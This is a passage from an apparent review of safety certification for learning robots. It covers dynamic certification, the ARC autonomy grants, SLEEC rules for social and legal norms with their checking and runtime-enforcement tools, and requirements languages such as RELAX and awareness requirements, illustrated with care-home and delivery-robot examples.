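If the certifier requires at least 90%, p1 can be as high as about 0.21. The limit falls to 0.10 if the requirement is 95%, and to 0.02 if it is 99%. These figures assume the drone takes off again at once. If each minute on the ground carries a 5% risk, and the drone reconnects after each minute with probability p2, the 90% requirement limits p1 to 0.11 when p2 is 0.5, and to 0.03 when p2 is 0.1.

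A threshold like this is much quicker to check than a collision rate, because lost connections are common and collisions are rare. Nineteen hops without a loss, or 160 hops with 16 losses, are enough to show with 95% confidence that p1 is below 0.15. In the toy example, p1 of 0.15 corresponds to a collision on 0.75% of hops, and showing directly that the rate is no higher would take about 400 hops without a collision. Checking the threshold instead can shorten testing, but only if the rest of the model is right. Somebody still has to establish the 5%, and the true figure could be far higher if the robot tends to stop where the signal fails.

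The gridworld also leaves out nearly everything that makes flying difficult. The proposers defend it by arguing that an agent that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to be safe in the real one. That argument justifies using the model to reject designs, but it is a much weaker reason to approve them, since a drone that succeeds on the grid can still fail in a gust of wind. The proposers also wrote that once testing and modelling agree, dynamic certification has ensured acceptable and safe behaviour. This claim is too strong, because the tests and the model can both omit the same situation, and the proposers accept elsewhere that no autonomous system can be safe all the time.

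More importantly for adaptive systems, the drone's software stays the same throughout the example, and only the designer's knowledge of the radio link improves. The method could in principle cover a machine that changes, because a parameter can also represent something like a perception module's error rate, which would be updated after the module is retrained. For the care-home robot, someone would have to estimate all such values again every month. A new habit that corresponds to none of the parameters, such as cutting corners more tightly, would not appear in the model.

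### From drones to robots on the pavement

The 2024 extension gives more weight to people and institutions. Bakirtzis and colleagues describe three layers that a certifier has to consider together. The sociotechnical context determines which requirements apply and how each group interprets them. The context of use determines which of those requirements matter in a particular situation, given the stakes and who is present. At the system level, someone may have to examine how the machine itself works.

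Difficulties in one layer affect the others. Suppose a city requires delivery robots to give way to people with reduced mobility. Wheelchair users, shopkeepers and the operator may disagree about what giving way means on a narrow pavement. If the robot's software can't tell a person with a walking stick from one with an umbrella, the operator may have to keep it off crowded streets, and that could conflict with what customers were promised.

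The chapter's example is a delivery robot for busy cities. Engineers begin with a formal model, a draft blueprint of the robot's design and required behaviour. Writing it reveals conflicts early, for example that the robot should deliver quickly but shouldn't speed through crowds. The engineers then run simulations, and after that they test the robot in a purpose-built mock town or a secluded part of a real one, in situations where it is likely to fail. The robot goes out on ordinary streets only after these tests, and its operators monitor it closely there and use the data to correct the model. Bakirtzis and colleagues doubt that any single set of standards could fit all cities for long. They expect the robot to change throughout its life, and they treat its updates as a normal part of certification.

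Under dynamic certification, a drone might start with daylight flights over countryside, then gain permission to fly over towns or at night, and lose that permission if its performance gets worse or a new risk comes to light. Bakirtzis and colleagues say the method needs clear thresholds for both widening and narrowing permission, but they don't propose any.

It is also unclear which pair should come next. The chapter describes gathering information about "nearby" uses and contexts before extending permission to them, but nearness is hard to measure. The care home's upstairs corridor may have the same width and carpet as the one downstairs, but if only the upstairs residents have dementia, it could be a very different place for a robot that relies on people stepping aside.

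Bakirtzis and colleagues call "deploy and monitor" a "recipe for repeated failures and harmful incidents", and warn that without better predictive methods dynamic certification could become a checklist that repeats that approach. Their proposal differs from simply releasing a robot and watching it because, before permission widens, someone must be able to predict how the robot will behave in the new context accurately enough to justify exposing people to it. That ability is mostly still missing for learned behaviour among people, and the chapter calls for research that includes better simulation of pedestrians.

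They also acknowledge assuming that regulators or other independent experts can recognise good behaviour and enforce it. Laws may not fit AI systems, or may be too imprecise to apply to a particular machine. If the assumption fails, a flexible certificate could be worse than a fixed one, because a weak regulator would face repeated requests to widen permission and have little basis for refusing them.

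Dynamic certification has not yet had a field trial. Six universities, led by the University of Texas at Austin, are now researching it together. According to *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026), they are studying how to record the safety expectations of different groups, how to verify components that learn, and how safety guarantees weaken outside tested conditions, which is the problem of nearby contexts. The project's example domains are firefighting on ships and countermeasures against underwater mines. Both are dangerous and change quickly, but they involve trained crews, so success there would provide little evidence about safety for members of the public who meet a robot by chance.

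### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Drug approval is the main precedent for dynamic certification. The 2022 proposal calls the FDA's procedures an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, since the agency first approves a drug for narrow uses and then approves broader ones as evidence of safety grows. London and Danks, who had already proposed staged approval for self-driving cars, give the fullest version of the argument. In their view, drugs and automated vehicles pose the same kind of problem because each works only as part of a complex, changing environment, and nobody knows every factor that makes it succeed or fail.

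London and Danks therefore want regulators to approve an "ensemble" of the hardware, the software and the developers' assumptions about where and how the vehicle will operate. An agency modelled on the FDA could keep vehicles off the market until they met its benchmarks, monitor them afterwards and order modifications. It could also demand data from every stage of development, under confidentiality rules. They accept that this would slow some development and that the industry might capture the agency. They also expect political resistance, because the costs would fall on a few developers while the benefits would be spread across the public.

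The comparison with drugs is weakest on change, the point that matters most for adaptive systems. A drug's active ingredient stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, so evidence about it accumulates for years. A robot that receives a new model every month is more like a drug whose formula changes during the trial. Re-evaluating the robot after each change, as London and Danks want, would deal with this, but drug regulators don't have long experience of re-evaluating a product every few weeks.

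Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, pedestrians can't give informed consent before they share the road with a test vehicle. London and Danks concede that confirmatory testing is partly an experiment on people who never agreed to it. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that an agency with the power to stop the experiment is better than the present system. That supports having such an agency, but it doesn't replace consent. Care homes fall in between, because some residents can consent but others can't, and visitors usually won't have been asked.

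Drugs also reach most patients through a doctor, who knows the risks and decides case by case. Nobody plays that role when a pedestrian meets a delivery robot. And while patients differ in how they react to a drug, robots with the same software are likely to share the same faults, so a bad release can put a whole fleet at risk overnight.

The history of drug approval also gives some idea of how quickly regulators narrow a permission they have granted. Under the FDA's accelerated approval pathway, a cancer drug can reach patients on early evidence such as shrinking tumours, provided that the maker confirms the benefit later. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) examined the 161 approvals that rested on trials without a control group, from the pathway's start in 1992 to August 2025.

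| Outcome | Approvals | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 71 | 3.8 years on average |
| Still awaiting confirmation | 67 | 18 past the deadline for the confirmatory trial |
| Withdrawn | 23 | 5.0 years on average, from 1.3 to 10.1 years |

Sixteen of the 23 withdrawals came after a later trial had failed to show the expected benefit, and only two were for safety reasons. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) found a larger share verified in a partly overlapping group of 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. Of these, 51 were verified, 23 were still open and 16 had been withdrawn. Twenty-seven of the 90 had evidence that patients lived longer.

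Over five years, the care-home robot would go through about 60 monthly versions, so a regulator working at this pace would be withdrawing permission from software that no longer existed. The drug figures don't carry over directly, because they mostly concern whether a drug works in patients who often have few other options, and a cancer trial may need years of follow-up. Robots can send in their logs the same day, and a maker can switch off a feature remotely. But the 18 overdue trials show that companies can miss a deadline for evidence and keep their permission in the meantime. To work, dynamic certification needs a rule for what happens when the evidence doesn't arrive.

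### ARC and permission that lapses

Eide and Holt (September 2026) answer that question by proposing that permission lapse automatically. Their paper, *ARC*, describes Autonomous Robotics Compliance, a three-layer scheme from their company, Wybe Labs. A benchmark tests whether the robot's AI model respects physical safety limits, an independent body certifies the complete robot's abilities, and the site where it works then authorises particular tasks.

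Each authorisation, or grant, covers one robot, one class of task and one site. A robot could hold a grant to carry meals in one care home but have no permission to do the same in the home next door. A grant is similar to a (use, context) pair, but narrower. Evidence from an industrial site doesn't count towards a grant in a care home, nor does evidence from a care home count towards one in a private household. Bakirtzis and colleagues would reason from one context to a nearby one, whereas ARC requires the robot to qualify again.

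ARC also limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. The autonomy scale runs from A0 (remote control by a person) to A5 (fully open autonomy), which no robot can currently obtain under the scheme.

| Learning mode | How the robot changes | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| LM0 | It stays frozen | A4, limited high autonomy |
| LM1 | It receives versioned releases after regression tests, which check that old abilities still work | A4, limited high autonomy |
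| LM2 | It learns on site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| LM3 | It learns from the whole fleet | A2, supervised task autonomy, unless each site controls which changes it accepts |

A robot can fall under several of these modes at once, as the care-home robot would under LM1, LM2 and LM3. If the strictest cap applied, staff would have to supervise its tasks, which would remove much of the reason for leasing it. The maker could raise the cap by letting each home test and accept releases separately, and by stopping the robot from learning from residents. The caps give makers a reason to choose forms of learning that others can inspect. But Eide and Holt don't show that the caps match the actual risks, and a carefully tested fleet update may well be safer than a habit learned on site.

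The worked example is a robot that delivers meals in a care home. Its invented certification scores average 857, but it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, where the certifying body requires 750, so it receives a provisional grant at A2. To reach A3, it needs at least 400 hours of supervised work on that task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours and no unresolved incident involving an injury or a near miss. When something goes wrong, it must also follow its prescribed fallback steps at least 98% of the time, for instance by securing what it is holding, withdrawing to a safe position and calling the responsible person.

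A 400-hour trial is too short to test the intervention limit, which allows the robot to need help only once in that time. If interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, a robot whose true rate equals the limit has a 26% chance of needing help more than once and so failing. A robot that needs help twice as often as allowed still has a 41% chance of passing. Even if a robot needs no interventions in 400 hours, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals without empirical validation, and hope that a Nordic research programme on robots in elderly care, running until 2029, will provide data for setting them.

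If a robot stops meeting the conditions of its grant, the grant is automatically suspended and the robot drops one autonomy level. A minor injury or near miss also leads to automatic suspension, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, leads to revocation. Under the drug pathway a company could keep its permission while its evidence was overdue, whereas under ARC the company or the care home would have to act to get permission back.

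An automatic rule still depends on the records it uses. The site operator and a named person at the site are responsible for the grant, and the home that saves staff time when the robot moves up to A3 may also keep the log of interventions. A carer who nudges the robot out of a doorway might not record it, particularly if one more entry would suspend the robot during the lunch round. Counting interventions could also discourage staff from stepping in early. An outside body could reduce this problem by checking the log against the robot's recordings, but ARC leaves open which institutions would issue, suspend and audit its credentials.

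*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a follow-up paper, shows how hard it is to set requirements for even one task, moving a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. A robot must pass on every critical ability, so excellent positioning can't make up for poor fall detection. The robot needs at least 20 complete transfers to show that it controls its grip safely, but the paper notes that 20 transfers without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%. The profile allows no missed falls, but the minimum test is 15 simulated falls, and a robot that detects all 15 could still miss nearly one in five.

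Under the profile, if trained evaluators can't agree closely enough on how well a robot preserves a patient's dignity, certification doesn't cover it, and the site must supervise it during every transfer. This is sensible for a requirement that nobody can yet measure reliably, although it moves the work to care staff. No robot has gone through the assessment. Wybe Labs has a commercial interest in such governance tools, and its paper on measuring how far a robot's behaviour drifts after certification is still in preparation.

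## Case studies in writing social and legal norms as testable robot requirements

Before anyone can certify that a robot respects dignity, privacy or consent, someone must define that in terms an engineer can test. One well-developed way to do this is the SLEEC rule, which writes a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm as a trigger, a response and exceptions. Most of the work consists of case studies by groups in York, Toronto and L'Aquila, Italy. These show in detail which mistakes people make in writing such rules, but they cover only a few chosen systems, so they can't show how common the mistakes are elsewhere.

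### From principles to rules

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the original method, using a robot that helps people dress at home as its example. A group of stakeholders starts with general principles such as autonomy and privacy. Because these are too abstract for a robot to act on, the group chooses a more concrete proxy for each one. Obtaining the user's assent, for example, is a proxy for autonomy. The group then matches the proxies with things the robot can do, such as recognising speech or closing curtains, and writes a simple first rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

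Next the group looks for ways the rule could do harm. If the user is undressed, open curtains expose her to the street, so the group adds an exception that has the robot keep them closed and explain why. But the refusal might upset her badly, so a second exception has the robot open them if she is highly distressed. The group keeps adding exceptions until more no longer seem to improve the rule. Townsend and colleagues don't expect any rule to cover every circumstance, since such a rule would be too long to use, and they treat all rules as open to revision.

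In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) place this method within a longer process of five stages:

1. Developers list what the robot can sense and do.
2. Stakeholders write the rules.
3. Software checks the rules for contradictions, gaps and similar faults.
4. Developers build the rules into the robot, through its training data and through guardrails, which are separate software that blocks or requires certain actions during operation.
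5. Engineers verify that the robot's design obeys the rules.

If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. If the team can't fix the problem, it should cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a good outcome because it keeps a machine that would violate norms out of use.

### The form of a rule

Stakeholders write the rules in a restricted language close to ordinary English:

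when *trigger* and *guard* then *response* within *time limit*, unless *exception* then *alternative response*

The trigger is an event, such as a fall. The guard is a condition that the robot checks when the event happens, such as whether it is night. The guard, the time limit and the exceptions are optional. If an exception applies and has no alternative response, the robot has no duty under that rule.

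The word "unless" is less clear than it seems. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" suggests that the robot keeps them closed if she is undressed. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that this is only a suggestion, and that the sentence strictly covers only the case in which she is dressed. The writers therefore have to add what happens otherwise. With both exceptions, the curtain rule becomes three plain instructions for a robot that someone has asked to open the curtains:

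- If the user is dressed, open them.
- If she is undressed and not highly distressed, keep them closed and explain why.
- If she is undressed and highly distressed, open them.

### The fall and the smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues work through their process with ALMI, a prototype home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It has wheels and an arm, helps its user cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency. The project chose these tasks together with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

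- **Smoke rule:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **Fall rule:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Both rules are reasonable on their own. The second lets someone who has slipped but feels fine avoid an unwanted ambulance. But suppose the smoke alarm sounds one minute after such a fall.

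| Minute | What happens | Fall rule | Smoke rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls and does not assent to a call | Bars a call until minute 4 | Not triggered |
| 1 | The smoke alarm sounds | Still bars a call | Requires a call by minute 3 |
| 3 | The deadline for the smoke alarm passes | Still bars a call | Broken, if the robot has waited |
| 4 | The ban ends | Allows a call | Already one minute late |

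If the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall, the robot has to break one of the rules, because the call is due within two minutes of the alarm but banned until four minutes after the fall. An alarm at minute 3 causes no conflict, because the robot can call between minutes 4 and 5. In their discussion, Calinescu and colleagues give three minutes both for the ban and for the period in which an alarm causes a conflict, but neither figure matches the rule as they wrote it.

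They repair the fall rule by shortening the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds at minute 1, the robot then has the full two minutes to call. Even if the alarm sounds at the moment of the fall, the robot still has one minute.

The repair works less well if the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot still hasn't called 90 seconds after the alarm, and the user then falls and refuses help. The call is due within 30 seconds, but the new ban lasts a minute. A robot that calls as soon as the alarm sounds avoids this problem. The ban could also be extended if the fall detector reports the same person every 30 seconds and she keeps refusing, because each report starts another minute. Giving fire priority over a refusal would be safer. Calinescu and colleagues do this when they describe the robot's guardrails, but not in the revised rule.

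The fall rule has another fault, which is that an unconscious person can't assent. The original wording bars a call for four minutes in that case, and doesn't require one afterwards. In the revised version, the ban applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent:

when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent, in which case do not call for 1 minute

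To follow this rule, the robot must be able to tell whether someone is responsive, for instance by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply. That ability wasn't on the original list, so the correction means the developers must return to the first stage.

Verification, the fifth stage, can find faults in the robot's design even when the rules are sound. In an example with ALMI, engineers had let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checking software found a sequence in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and another two to get her assent and call for help, a total of five minutes when the rule allows four. The software checks a model of the robot's control logic, from which other tools can generate code. This check doesn't show that a learned fall detector will detect the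 fall.

### What the two checking methods detect

Rules can be faulty in several ways besides contradicting each other.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation the robot can't obey every rule | The fall and the smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule would not allow any new behaviour | A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes, when two others already require it within 20 |
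| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something harmful | No rule stops the robot from filming a resident while she dresses |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules forbid something the robot is meant to do | No call for an unconscious person |

The first method treats each rule as a process that unfolds over time and compares the rules in pairs to detect conflicts and redundancies. The second, which Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, examines the whole set of rules at once and detects all four faults. Its software, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to search for sequences of events with particular properties.

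The solver tests whether a rule is redundant by searching for a sequence that breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule adds nothing. To test for insufficiency, stakeholders describe a harmful behaviour, and the solver searches for a sequence that contains it and still obeys every rule. To test for over-restrictiveness, stakeholders describe a desirable behaviour, and the rules are too strict if no permitted sequence contains it. To find a conflict, the solver searches for a situation in which an event triggers a rule while other rules block the required response. The software then shows the sequence and highlights the clauses responsible.

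The tests for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness cover only behaviour that somebody has described. If nobody mentions filming, the software won't report that the rules allow it. The search for conflicts also omits one class of conflict, so a set of rules can pass this search and still contain conflicts.

### Nine case studies

Nick Feng and colleagues tried LEGOS-SLEEC on nine systems. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, working in small mixed teams. They reviewed the rules by hand before its developers ran the software, so their review had missed the faults in the table.

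| System | Purpose | Rules | Conflicts | Gaps (insufficiency) | Other faults | Rules added in repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | Home care | 39 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| ASPEN | Diagnosing and treating tree disease | 15 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| AutoCar | Giving way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
| BSN | Monitoring patients' health | 29 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DressAssist | Helping people dress | 31 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
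| CSI-Cobot | Factory robots working beside people | 20 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| DAISY | Directing patients in an emergency department | 26 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| DPA | Checking data-processing agreements | 26 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD | Keeping drivers attentive | 28 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The figures add up to 68 genuine faults, of which 38 were gaps and 20 were conflicts. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 62.) The stakeholders dismissed another six reported gaps as spurious, because their descriptions of the harmful behaviour had been too general. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the 20 to 33 conditions that the system could sense. A person reading the list could easily miss such a combination.

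Teams mostly repaired the faults by adding rules, which made up 60% of the changes. AutoCar started with 19 rules and gained 20 more. The stakeholders judged one fault in SafeSCAD too complex to resolve in the session.

The evidence that the software is usable is weaker than the evidence that it finds faults. The stakeholders understood its explanations and said they would rather have skipped the manual review, which would have saved them at least ten hours. But they were also co-authors of the study, although they worked separately from the software's developers, and the study did not compare them with a group that didn't use the software.

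*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports complaints about the tool's first version from a similar panel that included a doctor. Panel members had to guess where they had made typing errors, and the explanations listed the value of every condition, relevant or not. The improved version shows only relevant conditions and completes words as the user types. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer then tried both versions on different case studies, and all four were faster with the new one. On average, the time to understand and resolve a conflict fell by 43%, and the time for a gap by 52%. Some of this gain came from the automatic completion. The trial also compared two versions of one tool, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with careful reading. The paper reports only 40 faults in total for what appear to be the same 233 rules, without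 explaining the difference.

### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate program that makes a robot follow rules during operation, which checking the rules in advance does not do. The program reads the robot's sensors, determines which rules apply, and sends the robot the actions they require. These actions override whatever the robot had planned. The robot's own software carries them out, so the program could in principle work with a robot whose behaviour is learned.

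In the example, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre follows nine rules as it guides diabetic patients through exercises and meals. The researchers generated 750 test cases by randomly varying the conditions in the rules, such as whether a patient is tired or a room is too warm. They ran the tests on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, with the enforcement program on a separate computer connected by Wi-Fi. Software simulated the care robot's perception and actions. The program selected the expected action in all 750 cases, taking 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most. That delay hardly matters for rules that allow a minute or more, but it could matter for emergency braking.

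In another 5,500 tests with artificial rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed small for rule sets as large as those in the nine case studies. The researchers also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot. The prototype they used doesn't yet support time limits, so it couldn't enforce the ALMI fall rule as written.

The perfect score shows that the program applied the rules as its designers understood them. It doesn't show that the rules give good results, as the exercise rule illustrates. If a patient isn't exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. There are three exceptions, in this order:

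1. If the patient did fewer repetitions than planned, the robot encourages her.
2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to continue.
3. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The program checks each exception only if all the earlier ones hold. If a patient completes every repetition but hurts her knee, the first exception doesn't hold, so the robot shows her the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary control software. In the version of the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the outermost exception that holds takes effect, so the robot would alert the nurse. The same English sentence can therefore produce different behaviour in two systems. Tests can't reveal this difference if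 their expected answers are based on the same reading of the sentence as the program.

### Who takes part in writing the rules

Townsend and colleagues want a broad group to write the rules, including users, carers, advocacy groups, community leaders and members of the public as well as professionals. The case studies involved a much narrower group. The panel for the nine systems consisted of professionals, and nobody took part as a patient or resident. For the rehabilitation robot, De Sanctis and colleagues consulted a convenience sample of four academics in computer science and related fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules. Such experts can spot an ambiguous clause, but they may not know what it is like to live with a robot that, for example, wakes them for lunch.

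Broader consultation wouldn't necessarily produce agreement. Townsend and colleagues accept that discussion may uncover deeper disagreements, and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. In their view, a fair process gives the rules legitimacy even without consensus, and where principles conflict, the stakeholders judge which matters most in that setting. This leaves open what happens when the stakeholders are divided. In the interviews about the rehabilitation robot, for example, two experts thought that refusing to share a patient's data without consent protected her autonomy, while a third thought it only reflected a legal duty. The researchers adopted the third expert's view. This changed only the label on the rule, but a similar split over whether to call an ambulance would affect what the robot did.

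### Vague words and fuzzy logic

Terms such as "undressed" and "highly distressed" have no sharp boundary, but the robot must decide whether they apply. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. A user scores each type of clothing by how dressed it makes her feel and sets a threshold. The robot adds up the highest score from each type, so a second pair of socks doesn't raise the total.

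In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, and a full dress 1, with a threshold of 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers total 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. In another example with slightly different scores, a sock and a hat total 0.23, so she counts as undressed. Someone who feels exposed in a nightgown can give it a lower score, and the robot will keep the curtains closed when they wear one, without any change to the rule.

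This makes it easier to adapt a rule to a new user and lets anyone who wants to dispute the boundary see where it is. But someone still has to choose the numbers. To assess distress, Assadi and Inverardi combine age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. For a 40-year-old, they class a heart rate between 90 and 153 as medium and one above 180 as high. Those figures match the usual exercise range and maximum for that age, so a person sitting still with a pulse of 150 would count as medium. Heart rate also can't distinguish distress from exertion. The calculation is precise, but its result depends on how well the measurements indicate distress.

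### Sensors that misjudge assent

A robot can obey a correct rule and still do the wrong thing if it misjudges the situation. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that ALMI's speech recognition misses 5% of the replies in which a fallen user says she wants help. In those cases, the robot would wrongly conclude that she doesn't assent. Under the revised rule, it wouldn't call an ambulance for a minute, and after that nothing would require it to call unless it asked again. The robot could also miss a clear refusal, decide that the user is unresponsive, and call an ambulance she didn't want.

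Better microphones wouldn't solve the problem, because assent is more than a spoken yes or no. A person with dementia and a broken hip may say "I'm fine", and the rule would count this as a valid refusal. She may also change her mind after 20 seconds, but in the logic that LEGOS-SLEEC uses, the robot checks the condition only when the rule is triggered, so the ban would still last its full duration. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that consent may need renewal only after days or weeks, whereas a robot processes sensor data in fractions of a second. Developers have to decide how often the robot should ask for consent.

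### When a norm, a user or a capability changes

Keeping the rules separate from the learned model lets makers change either one without changing the other, even if they retrain the model every month. Calinescu and colleagues give a new consent or emergency protocol as an example of a change that needs only new guardrails. Their process implies different further work after a rule change than after retraining.

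| What changes | Example | What someone has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A norm | The care home wants the robot to call its own staff before emergency services | Discussion of the rule, checks on the whole set, and verification of the design |
| A user | A new resident wants silence while exercising | Only the setting, if a rule already provides for it; otherwise the same work as for a new norm |
| A capability | The maker replaces the fall detector | Tests of the detector, and a review of every rule that depends on it |
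| The learned model | Retraining alters how the robot moves or recognises speech | Tests of every condition the rules rely on, and verification if the control logic has changed |

Changing a single rule requires checking the whole set again, because conflicts arise from combinations of rules. LEGOS-SLEEC analysed each of the nine systems in less than a minute, but Nick Feng and colleagues put the human work at around 140 hours in total, or about 16 hours per system. A maker could repeat that work every month, but a care home might struggle to bring residents, relatives, nurses and a lawyer together so often.

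These checks are most likely to miss changes caused by retraining. Suppose the old speech model missed 5% of requests for help and the new one misses 10%. The fall rule hasn't changed, so LEGOS-SLEEC finds nothing new, and the enforcement program still selects the action the rule requires. Yet the robot now withholds twice as many calls that people wanted. To catch this, the maker would have to measure again how accurately the robot detects each condition after every release, ideally with the people who live in the home.

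Who may revise a rule is also unsettled. De Sanctis and colleagues give the task to "SLEEC experts", with an administrator who configures the system and reads its logs. They also suggest that rules could follow individual users' values, and that users might one day negotiate with the robot about what it does. In a care home, a resident might want a longer ban on emergency calls, her daughter might want none, and the manager might worry about liability. The method doesn't specify whose wish prevails. Even a small edit can be risky, since returning the ban from one minute to four would recreate the conflict with the smoke alarm. Under dynamic certification, such an edit could also undermine the evidence the certifier relied on to permit a use.

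Calinescu and colleagues list adaptation to new norms during operation as an unsolved problem, because the robot would have to recognise that a norm had changed and still keep the guarantees established before deployment. The program built by De Sanctis and colleagues can accept new rules without changes to the robot's own software, but in their experiments they loaded each set of rules before the tests began. If a rule could be replaced during a task, someone would also need to decide beforehand how the change would take effect. For example, if ALMI received the revised fall rule two minutes into a four-minute ban, it might be allowed to call at once or have to wait for the old ban to end.

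## Experiments with requirements checked and revised while the system runs

Swapping a rule during a task is risky, but engineers can also write requirements that allow for change from the start, by specifying how far a robot may depart from a requirement or how often it must meet one. These methods come from research on self-adaptive software, which adjusts its own settings when conditions change. The usual examples are offices, ambulance dispatch and underwater vehicles. Robots that learn are harder to handle because retraining can change their behaviour without changing any setting.

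### Requirements that can bend

*RELAX*, a 2009 requirements language by Whittle, Sawyer and colleagues, separates requirements that must always hold from those that a system may temporarily loosen. It keeps the usual word "shall" and adds phrases such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" and "as close as possible to". The engineer first decides whether a requirement is essential, in which case nobody may relax it. Otherwise, the engineer adds one of the phrases and lists which facts about the surroundings are relevant, which sensors are available, how their readings reveal those facts, and which other requirements depend on this one.

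For the care-home robot, the 50-centimetre stopping distance would be essential, but reminders to drink could be flexible:

The robot SHALL remind each resident to drink AS CLOSE AS POSSIBLE TO every 2 hours.

If the lift breaks down, the robot can then arrive late without violating the requirement. Whittle and colleagues reject the alternative of writing a separate rule for each problem, such as a broken lift or a blocked corridor, because those rules would cover only the situations that somebody foresaw.

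RELAX uses fuzzy logic to define the flexible phrases. In one illustration, a value of 2 scores 1 as a match for "roughly 2", and the score falls steadily to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5. On that scale, a reminder after two and a quarter hours would score 0.5.

A score of 0.5 is awkward for a certifier, who has to decide whether the robot passes. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) criticises RELAX because fuzzy logic supports only a claim about the degree to which a system meets a requirement. It also points out that "as early as possible" technically permits any later time. The care home could solve both problems by adding a fixed limit, such as no more than four hours between reminders. The robot would then use the flexible phrase for planning, and an inspector could check the limit.

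Degrees of satisfaction can also be used to compare designs. *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots and Systems* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) uses them to partially rank designs for a home-care robot that interacts with a person. Some designs are better than others, and the rest involve trade-offs between requirements. A maker could compare releases in the same way. If version 4.3 gave more punctual reminders than 4.2 but stopped less reliably for people, neither would rank above the other, and somebody would have to decide which requirement matters more.

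### Requirements about other requirements

An awareness requirement sets a target for how often a system meets another requirement, or how often an assumption holds. *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems* (Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues, 2011) develops the idea with an ambulance dispatch system. One requirement is that ambulances arrive within 10 minutes 60% of the time and within 15 minutes 80% of the time, measured daily. Another is that the communication networks, which the design assumes are working, work 99% of the time. An awareness requirement can also set a target for another awareness requirement. For example, a search of the call database must succeed 95% of the time each week, and it must meet this weekly target 75% of the time each month.

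The care home could require the robot to deliver 98% of meals without help each week. It could also copy a trend requirement from the ambulance system, under which a monthly success rate must not fall twice in a row. This rule can miss a robot that gets slightly worse with each release. For example, a rate that goes from 95% to 94%, stays there for a month and then drops to 93% never falls twice in a row. If the rate only fluctuates at random around a steady level, any three consecutive months have a one in six chance of being in falling order, so the rule would also often raise false alarms.

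Souza and colleagues also let a system change its own targets. If ambulances miss their daily target, the system messages all users and lowers the two percentages to 50% and 70%, so that it sends another message only if performance gets worse. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeated messages, but if the targets were part of a certificate, the system would have lowered the standard it had to meet. A certifier would therefore need to keep the certified threshold separate from the one that triggers messages.

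In 2015, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a related approach focused on the assumptions behind a safety analysis. Engineers watch for leading indicators, which can show that an assumption is failing before anyone is hurt. For example, the care-home robot's analysis might assume that residents rarely step in front of the robot. The number of sudden stops per week would then be a leading indicator, and if it rose, engineers would need to review the analysis even if the robot had never touched anyone.

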